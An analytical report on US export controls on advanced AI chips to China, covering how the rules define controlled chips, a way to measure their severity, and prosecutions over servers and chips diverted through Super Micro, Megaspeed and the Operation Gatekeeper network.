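# US export controls on AI chips to China: smuggling, enforcement gaps, rare earths and Taiwan

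## What the chip controls cover and how to measure their severity

US export controls on AI chips bar companies from sending the most powerful AI processors to China without the US government's permission. The first controls took effect in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them and has revised them repeatedly. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips, but factories in Taiwan make them, so the rules have to reach well outside the United States to work. Opinions differ on how well the controls work. Chinese companies still obtain advanced computing power by buying some chips under licence, smuggling others, renting time on machines in third countries and buying chips from Chinese designers.

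### Why AI takes so many chips

AI chips are good at doing huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time, while ordinary processors are good at long chains of varied instructions. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processors (GPUs) that draw images in video games. Large language models need such chips because they consist of billions of numbers, called weights, and producing even one word involves multiplying by a great many of them. Training, the process that sets the weights, repeats this over trillions of words of text and adjusts the weights as it goes.

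*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the EU AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and still a common yardstick, can do at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips spend much of a real training run waiting for data, so this estimate assumes 40 percent of that speed. At that rate, one H100 would need about 800 years to reach 10^25 operations, while 10,000 would need a month if the links between them were fast enough for the cluster to work as one machine.

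AI chips can lose time waiting for data from memory. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the chip to a very fast assembly-line worker who keeps running out of parts. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking layers of memory right beside the processor. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all HBM, and BIS has also restricted its sale to China since 2024.

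According to Ansari, the computing power behind leading models doubled roughly every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over thirteen years. Ansari also explains why governments that want to influence AI target chips rather than algorithms. A few companies make the hardware, officials can count it, and large training runs use a lot of electricity in buildings that are hard to hide.

### What the US government wants from the controls

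The original justification was largely military. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for signals intelligence and jamming, and to do the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. One of BIS's examples was China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used US processors to build two supercomputers that BIS believed supported nuclear weapons work. BIS restricted sales to the university in 2015. It also cited surveillance of Chinese citizens as a reason for the controls.

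A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) addressed AI models more directly. It raised the concern that China would train advanced models on advanced chips, then use those models to design and operate better weapons. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had already gone further in September 2022, when he called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS. That goal is much broader than keeping processors out of weapons laboratories, because it makes every large Chinese AI developer a target, whether or not it works for the army.

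BIS treats civilian and military uses together because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. BIS argued that this makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in military programmes. If so, a ban on military buyers alone would catch few of those goods.

The aims have become less settled since. When BIS opened a path in January 2026 for sales of Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100, its head Jeffrey Kessler said in the announcement that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is a commercial argument that Chinese developers who build on American chips keep American suppliers in business. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) complain that the government has never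 said whether it means to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth, or only shape the conditions under which it grows. The complaint is fair, and it matters for measurement because a control could do well on one of these aims and badly on another.

### How the rules work

Some exports need a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. According to *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide for companies by the law firm Morrison Foerster, whether one is needed depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. For AI hardware, what the item is matters most. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code. Code 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit assemblies that contain them, so a server full of H100s needs a licence just as a loose H100 does.

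A chip falls under 3A090 mainly because of its total processing performance, or TPP. To get the TPP, take the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Multiplying speed by bit length makes scores comparable between number formats. The H100 runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so its score is the same at both. The calculation must use the "dense" speed, which excludes a shortcut for skipping zeros. Nvidia's brochures include that shortcut, which doubles the figure. The main threshold is 4,800, and an H100 scores more than three times that. The A100, Nvidia's previous flagship, only just exceeds the threshold, at about 4,990.

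The first version of the rule applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia promptly and legally sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in remarks quoted by CSIS that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

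About a year later, in October 2023, BIS issued a rule that replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the die (the piece of silicon inside the chip). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match one forbidden chip. The strictest category, 3A090.a, now covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category, 3A090.b, covers weaker chips that meet either of two tests, according to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily: a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall outside both categories.

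From 2022, BIS reviewed most licence applications for China under a "presumption of denial", which in practice made the licence requirement close to a ban. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a second, higher threshold. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second still need a licence, but BIS now considers applications to ship them from the United States to China case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. An H100 falls below both limits even though it far exceeds the older TPP threshold of 4,800, so judging the rules by the older threshold alone overstates their severity.

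Licence requirements also depend on who the buyer is. Since November 2023, selling these chips to a company headquartered in China has required a licence wherever the company takes delivery, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore gets no exemption. Some exporters came to doubt that this rule still applied, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS also maintains the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled items without a licence. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

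The list's obvious weakness is that it covers only the companies it names, so a company owned by a listed one can escape the restrictions. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended the change for a year amid trade talks with Beijing (BIS 2025).

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made abroad. Without it, the other controls would matter little, because Nvidia could ship its chips straight to Shanghai from a Taiwanese foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The rule covers an item if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Leading foundries everywhere depend on American tools, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip. In 2022 BIS wrote one version for advanced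 chips bound for China and another for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. It also widened the Entity List version to cover 28 Chinese organisations, among them the defence university and the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek.

These provisions apply where the seller has "knowledge" of the destination or the user, which in export law includes having good reason to know. Such rules can cover goods made outside the United States. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a civil penalty of about $36 million against Bosch, whose German subsidiaries had supplied sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei. An earlier version of the rule, from 2020, covered these German goods because some of the equipment that produced them derived from US technology.

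BIS has expanded the controls "in fits and starts", in the words of Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and has scaled them back more than once.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips for China, with a presumption of denial |
| October 2023 | Performance density replaces link speed; Chinese-owned firms abroad need licences |
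| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing in three tiers; BIS drops enforcement in May |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for further chips, including Nvidia's H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies on a large scale |

### Severity

The text of a rule gives little idea of how much computing power it keeps from anyone. For that a measure is necessary, and a simple one is

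Severity = 1 − A/D

Here A is the computing power that Chinese users obtain over some period, and D is what they would have bought over that period without the controls. Severity is 0 if the controls change nothing and 1 if they leave Chinese users with no AI computing power.

A is the sum of four sources: imports under licence, chips from domestic production, smuggled chips, and remote access to chips in data centres outside China. Smuggling here means bringing a controlled chip into China in breach of US law. It usually involves diversion, the transfer of a chip from its declared buyer or destination to an unauthorised one. Researchers add up these sources by converting chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), counting one H100e for each 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. The conversion is crude because it ignores memory and the links between chips, so two sets of hardware with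 the same H100e total can differ a good deal in what they can train.

D has to cover the same kinds of supply as A. Without controls, Chinese companies would still have bought some Chinese chips and rented some foreign ones, so counting only imports from Nvidia in D would make the controls look weaker than they are.

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese users would have bought 100 units of computing power but got 10 under licence, 15 from Chinese factories, 10 from smugglers and 15 by renting abroad. Then A is 50 and severity is 0.5.

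D, the number of chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, is difficult to estimate because no one can observe it. The period before the controls is a poor baseline. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, weeks after the first rule, and the rush for AI chips came afterwards, so nearly all the demand that matters arose under the controls. Foundries also could not make enough advanced chips for everyone in those years, and unrestricted Chinese buyers would have had to outbid American ones. D is therefore smaller than the number of chips Chinese companies would have wanted at the going price.

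Analysts can estimate D from several proxies, but each has a bias. One is China's share of Nvidia's sales before October 2022, applied to the much larger sales of later years, which assumes that Chinese demand would have grown as fast as American demand. Another is a comparison of what Chinese and American technology companies spend on data centres, but the controls themselves affect Chinese spending, since firms may pay more for inferior chips or put off building. Orders for a newly legal chip show some of the unmet demand, but buyers who expect the rules to tighten again will order extra. A much higher price in Shenzhen than in California shows that a chip is scarce in China, but not how many more chips buyers there would take at the normal price, and part of the price gap pays the smuggler for the risk. At best, these proxies can probably give a range for D.

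#### On paper and in effect

Severity on paper is what the formula would give if everyone obeyed the rules, while severity in effect is based on what people actually do. In the invented example, removing the 10 smuggled units leaves A at 40, so severity is 0.6 on paper and 0.5 in effect.

The gap exists because regulators cannot check compliance with the controls. As Ansari points out, the controls rely on someone being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted users from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The rules provide no means of doing any of this.

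However, Tang and Tran warn that demand moves between channels. Tighter rules on renting may push companies toward smuggled hardware, and generous licensing may cut the demand for rented machines. The gap therefore doesn't measure the gain from perfect enforcement. If police stopped all the smuggling in the example and the buyers rented half as much computing power abroad instead, A would fall only to 45 and severity would rise to 0.55.

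Beijing's own policy also distorts the figure. According to reports that Tang and Tran cite, Chinese regulators have made approval for some foreign chips conditional on purchases of domestic ones, and have told firms not to buy abroad unless they must. When Beijing keeps out chips that Washington would license, A falls, and the formula attributes the shortfall to the American controls. An accurate estimate has to exclude that part of the shortfall.

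#### Large training runs and small military uses

A single national figure for severity also doesn't show which users lack chips. One of BIS's aims in 2022 was to prevent the use of supercomputers in weapons design. It defined a supercomputer as, among other things, a system that can do 100 quadrillion double-precision (64-bit) operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. An H100 can do about 67 trillion per second, so roughly 1,500 chips, which fit in fewer than 200 servers, would meet that threshold. Other military uses, such as running a trained model to sort radar images, plausibly need far fewer. If the military has priority for whatever chips are in the country, severity for uses of this size stays near zero even when the national figure is high, and a modest amount of smuggling is enough to keep it there.

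Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes tens of thousands of good chips in one place or connected by very fast links. Small lots scattered among dozens of owners are a poor substitute, so severity for training can be higher than the national figure. It can also be lower if the government or companies concentrate scarce chips on a few developers and make everyone else wait. The best military argument for the controls also concerns frontier training, because the 2023 rule addressed what advanced models could do for weapons design, and the armed forces' chip needs for such training are not small.

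Because the policy aims at a lead, it is useful to convert severity into time. If the computing power behind leading models doubles every six months, a developer with half as much is about six months behind in scale. A severity of 0.75 would mean a year, and 0.9 about twenty months. The conversion assumes that this pace of growth continues, that Chinese developers would have kept up with it without the controls, and that the computing power used for training shrinks in proportion to the total. It also ignores how far engineering can make up for having fewer chips, so the result is better treated as a ceiling on the delay than as a forecast.

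## Super Micro and Megaspeed: servers diverted through Southeast Asia

Nvidia sells many of its AI chips to companies that build and sell servers, including Super Micro Computer of California. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two other men with conspiring to send servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. In December they charged a fourth man and linked the scheme to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. One of the four has pleaded guilty. No court has tried the others, so most of this account still rests on allegations.

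### The $2.5 billion of servers

Prosecutors describe the scheme in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which announced the first indictment. Liaw was a Super Micro board member and its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

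According to the indictment, the three worked with brokers who had customers in China. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then put the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence for this. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the start of the alleged scheme to around October 2023, the month BIS closed the loophole for chips with slower links.

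Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the March announcement, though that figure is often quoted as the amount smuggled. The firmest figure for what reached China comes from prosecutors, who say that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. They also say that the scheme sent "massive quantities" overall, and the December indictment describes a plan to divert more than $2.5 billion worth. If they are right, the true total is between $510 million and $2.5 billion, or a little higher.

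Import records for Megaspeed, discussed below, imply an average price of about $34,000 per Nvidia chip. At that price, $510 million would buy roughly 15,000 chips, though this conversion is crude because servers contain much besides AI chips and the mix of models may differ. On this estimate, three weeks of shipments would have supplied about ten times as many H100s as are needed to meet BIS's 2022 definition of a supercomputer. They would also have made a fairly large training cluster if a single developer had received them all.

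### What each party was supposed to check

Export rules leave most of the checking to the companies in the supply chain. Nvidia is the first of these, because it decides how many scarce chips each server maker gets. The investor blog waterboystocks quotes a December 2024 message in which Liaw discusses with someone at Company-1 how to present their plans so that Nvidia would promise them B200s, chips from its newer Blackwell generation. According to the blog, Nvidia then saw forecasts that looked like real demand from a customer in Southeast Asia. If that account is accurate, the deception began before Super Micro had any servers to sell.

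Company-1, as the buyer, had to state truthfully who would use the machines. Super Micro's compliance team had to satisfy itself that the statement was true before the company approved the sale. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user. If so, the team was checking papers that its own senior colleagues had helped to falsify. Compliance staff are in a weak position to challenge a very large order when a co-founder and board member wants it to go through.

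In August 2025, Super Micro audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented, to confirm that the buyer still had the servers. According to prosecutors, the real servers had already gone to China, and the defendants had filled storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, replicas that looked right but did not work. The auditors saw rows of boxes with the right labels, which appeared to confirm that the servers were still there.

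BIS also inspects foreign buyers through end-use checks, which are meant to verify that a controlled item is where the exporter said it would be and that the declared user has it. Prosecutors say that before a Commerce Department inspection of Company-1's purchases, Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas and put serial number stickers on them. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded them doing it. The March announcement describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't give the result, so it is unclear whether the replicas fooled the government's inspectors as well as the company's.

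An inspector who switched on a few randomly chosen machines would have discovered the replicas at once. But even a perfect audit in August would have come about three months after the $510 million of shipments, too late to recover the chips. It could still have stopped the next sale and given investigators a lead.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed raises the same problem on a larger scale. According to Tom's Hardware, the company was formerly 7Road International, a Chinese gaming business with ties to the state. It quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. It runs data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia and rents Nvidia chips to clients including Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Renting to Chinese firms was lawful as long as the chips stayed outside China.

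Bloomberg reporters used customs data from the two countries to total Megaspeed's imports. The company imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a summary of their findings by the Thai news outlet Thairath. That came to around 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it inspected the company's data centres, according to the Bloomberg summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. At the average import price, even a gap of 20,000 chips would be worth nearly $700 million.

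The gap could have an innocent explanation. Customs records count chips as they cross a border, while an inspector counts only those on site on the day of the visit. Some of the hardware could have been in transit, in a warehouse, or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, describes a shortfall in the Malaysian data centres, which leaves open how much equipment was in Indonesia. A shipment that moved between the two countries could also appear in both countries' import records. Megaspeed might also have bought chips faster than it could install them.

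The last explanation has some support. In October 2025 the office of Senator Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, published a letter summarising press reports on Megaspeed, including one that US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. But the letter also describes near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, executives who mostly lived in China, and purchases routed through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions. None of this proves smuggling, but it is odd for the region's biggest buyer of AI chips.

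Megaspeed, or someone acting for it, may have sent the missing chips to China. Electricity use is one way to test this. If each chip and its share of the server draws about 1.5 kilowatts, 136,000 chips need around 200 megawatts before cooling, a load large enough to show up in grid connections and utility bills. Tom's Hardware reports that the data-centre capacity Megaspeed declared was too small for the hardware it had imported, which makes it unlikely that all the chips were running in its own buildings. The rest could have been in China, but they could also have been sitting in a warehouse, using no power.

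Counting boxes also can't settle whether chips were diverted, given what prosecutors say happened at Company-1. The chips inspectors saw are good evidence only if someone opened the packaging and tested the contents.

Megaspeed's ownership is also unclear. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, found that the company has a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed were really headquartered in China, the licence rule for Chinese firms abroad could have made its imports unlawful even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

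Singapore's police have also investigated Megaspeed. They found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, its former chief executive, had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). But they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and the government has barred her from re-entering the country. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

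### The December indictment

The Super Micro and Megaspeed matters were legally separate until 8 December 2026, when prosecutors in New York unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one in the same case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a new defendant alongside Liaw and Chang, and states that the diversion took place partly "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers".

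Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen, is the alleged financier. Prosecutors say he paid for servers meant for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide whom the orders were for. The indictment includes a photograph of him with Liaw at an American manufacturer's office in California, taken around January 2025. In messages about the diversion, the two men discussed Alice Huang, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). The indictment refers to a Megaspeed "Owner-1", and an unnamed source told Reuters that this is Huang.

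Prosecutors describe Company-1 as the buyer that Liaw and Chang directed, and Megaspeed as one of the parties for whom the defendants obtained servers, so the two cannot be assumed to be the same company. Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases and Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports cannot be added together because the overlap between them is unknown. The charges also do not include a count of missing chips that would explain the gap in Megaspeed's data centres.

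One of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to Justice Department statements in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Jamie McDonald, the US attorney in Manhattan, also said that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. If prosecutors can prove this, it bears directly on the original purpose of the controls. But a customer with military ties may also do civilian work, and neither statement specifies how many servers such customers received or what they used them for.

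| Person or company | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; awaits trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Charged in March; a fugitive |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Pleaded guilty in October to four counts |
| Shuwei Shao | Charged in December; a fugitive |
| Super Micro | Not charged; blames "three rogue individuals" |
| Megaspeed | Not charged, but under criminal investigation; denies breaking the law |
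| Alice Huang | Not a defendant; left Megaspeed in August 2025 |
| Nvidia | Not charged; says it complied with the controls |

Sun's plea is the only finding of guilt so far. He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. This is strong evidence that a diversion scheme existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did, and Liaw's lawyers can challenge Sun if he testifies. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence.

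Super Micro presents itself as a victim. It told reporters that the three men had subverted its compliance process, and that it had blocked Megaspeed from its business in February 2025. The March charges partly support this account, describing the compliance team as a target of the deception. But the $510 million of shipments began about two months after the block, and refusing one company by name cannot stop an order placed through another. Prosecutors say Shao's companies hid Megaspeed's part in orders.

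### What Nvidia knew and did

Nvidia long played down the problem. On 17 May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he saw no evidence of AI chips being diverted into China (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). When the Financial Times described a $1 billion black market that year, the company replied that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition" (Quartz, *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*). Data centres need service and support, it said, which it provides only for authorised products. Going without that support is a real drawback for smugglers' customers, but many evidently accept it.

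The timeline in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) makes the first denial look awkward. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, the month of Huang's remark, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang.

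Nvidia did cut off a very large customer within about a month of the government's request. Jensen Huang later said this was because Megaspeed would not open some boxes, according to the URL of a Fortune article linked in Oreskovic (2026), *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. That was a sensible reason to refuse further sales. But Nvidia didn't announce the decision, and when the New York Times investigated Megaspeed later in 2025, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, as Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reported. Publicly vouching for a former customer during an investigation is harder to defend than keeping quiet, which a company may have good reasons to do.

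The matter became a scandal in November 2026, when reports emerged that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation). Some US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. Sources told Reuters that the evidence so far pointed to someone who shared information rather than a trained spy, and Beijing denies that she is a spy. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November but soon returned as chief executive. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that President Trump telephoned him twice during his absence, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials give Nvidia's board assurances about his return.

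Huang had declined an invitation to appear before the Senate Banking Committee in June, offering senators a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead. In early December he answered questions from House members for more than 11 hours behind closed doors and then testified to the Senate committee in public. There he dropped his general denial, telling the committee's chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards, and he told Congress that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. Prosecutors unsealed the superseding indictment five days after the Senate hearing.

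Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know. He testified that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from the "customer's customer's customer". That fairly describes the Super Micro servers, whose chips passed through at least a server maker and a nominal buyer before reaching China. The defence is weaker for Megaspeed, because Nvidia had inspected its data centres. Huang also acknowledged that the relationship continued after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed and after he learned that Singapore's authorities had detained her. This is a serious conflict of interest, because his company had to judge hers, but it is not evidence that he helped anyone divert chips, and the December charges do not accuse him of doing so.

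The Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia could test the defence by showing what the government told the company and when. A Republican senator has demanded them, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Nvidia has since delayed its quarterly financial report while it examines possible export control violations.

The Commerce Department's conduct is also in dispute. 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, a Taiwanese news report, recounts a New York Times story that the department halted its Megaspeed inquiry in 2025 and passed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and cited the consent of senior Commerce officials. Commerce replied that those officials had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia and had not interfered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*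 (2026) attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department. Prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand back from a criminal case. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Why self-policing is weak

If the charges are true, the safeguards were all open to deception. End-user documents depended on the honesty of the people who wanted the sale. Inspectors on site visits assumed that anything that looked like a server was one. Super Micro and Nvidia each stopped dealing with Megaspeed, but an order for Megaspeed could be placed under another name. The government could have warned every other supplier by putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which requires no criminal conviction. As of mid-November 2026, more than a year after the site visit, it had not.

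Better audits would fix part of this, but companies have limited reason to pay for them. US law allows BIS to fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction. Suppose a seller keeps a share *m* of the price as profit, and *p* is the probability that the authorities catch a diversion and impose the maximum fine. The expected fine is greater than the profit only if

2*p* > *m*

A server maker with a margin of 10 percent should then refuse a sale it knows to be suspect if *p* is above 5 percent. A chip designer with a margin of 70 percent has reason to refuse only if *p* is above 35 percent. BIS rarely imposes the maximum fine, so the real thresholds are higher. Criminal charges and the loss of export privileges would hurt far more than a fine, but the US government would probably hesitate to cut off a company that the US AI industry depends on.

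The "knowledge" standard also gives companies a perverse incentive not to investigate sales too closely. When warning signs are faint, a thorough investigation can uncover facts that make it impossible for a company to defend a sale it otherwise could have. The standard still covers companies that ignore obvious signs, because "knowledge" includes having good reason to know.

When chips are scarce, Nvidia loses very little by turning away a suspect buyer, because it can sell the same chips to someone else. This makes it less plausible that Nvidia tolerated smuggling merely for the revenue. The same reasoning doesn't apply to everyone else in the supply chain, though. A server maker wants the largest possible share of a limited supply and needs large customers to justify its claim. A sales executive gets no credit for an order that a rival fills, and a broker earns nothing unless the deal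 goes through. In the Super Micro case, the people accused of deceiving the compliance team were the ones whose job was to sell.

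## Operation Gatekeeper and the smaller networks: what enforcement catches

The Super Micro charges concern senior people at a large manufacturer, but prosecutors have also pursued smaller operators who ordered restricted chips through front companies, often from sellers inside the United States. Operation Gatekeeper, which the US attorney in Houston announced on 8 December 2025, is the best documented of these cases because sworn statements by two federal agents describe which checks failed and when.

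### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (US Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas), Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT firm. Both have pleaded not guilty.

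The $160 million, which would have bought about 7,000 chips, includes failed attempts. In *Criminal Complaint*, BIS agent O'Neill (2025) swore that Hao Global bought at least $60 million worth. US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei said agents had kept about $100 million worth from going overseas, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The two figures add up to about $160 million. Hsu paid about $23,000 per chip, so $60 million would buy about 2,600. That is more than enough for a supercomputer by BIS's definition, though these chips left in separate lots for more than one buyer.

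Hsu's supplier was Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China reconstructed the orders from court records. In October 2024 Hao Global paid $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each carry up to eight chips. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was in the United States, so the sale looked domestic and needed no export licence. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them to Hong Kong via Singapore.

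Lenovo says that Hsu falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and nothing in the court records indicates that Lenovo took part in the scheme. But Ganjei described Hao Global as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", which was funded by more than $50 million in transfers from China. A seller that asked how such a company could pay for a $10.8 million order would have had good reason to refuse the sale.

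The second order, worth $55.6 million, was for 300 boards supposedly going to an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents stopped the first 32 in Atlanta in February 2025. The shipping information was wrong, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. The stop was a success for border enforcement, but the network kept operating for another three months.

It did so through warehouses around New York, where prosecutors say Gong's workers covered Nvidia's labels with labels for a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN". Exporters file their own declarations with the government, and from March to May 2025 a shipping company declared such goods as "adapters" that needed no licence. The filings left the export classification blank, which O'Neill calls a sign of possible diversion. They also listed the exporter as a Colorado company, but its address was a co-working space where nobody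 had heard of it. Any of these details could have prompted an inspection, but agents did not question the shipper until mid-May, after finding the chips by other means.

Agents found the hardware because, on 10 May, a representative of the logistics company storing it told them about pallets waiting in New Jersey. Two days later, an undercover agent went there and asked a worker why he was changing the labels. The worker said it was for "export purposes". The next day, agents removed more than $30 million worth of hardware.

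The smugglers apparently thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips. According to a second *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), one of them offered $1 million for the chips' return, subject to an inspection, and Yuan helped to find the inspectors. The inspectors examined the chips in a government warehouse while investigators watched on camera. An associate then wired the money to a government-controlled account, and agents detained the chips again when three lorries came to collect them.

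On the day Gatekeeper became public, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The announcement nearly ended a Houston chip-smuggling prosecution, apparently that of Gong and Yuan. In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt, who had indicated that a refusal would warrant dismissal, ordered the Justice Department to give the defence internal White House communications on chip sales, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). He withdrew the demand within weeks and delayed the trial, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council official, told CyberScoop that prosecutors must apply the law as it stood at the time. That seems right, particularly since an H200 bound for China still needs a licence and the accused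 had none.

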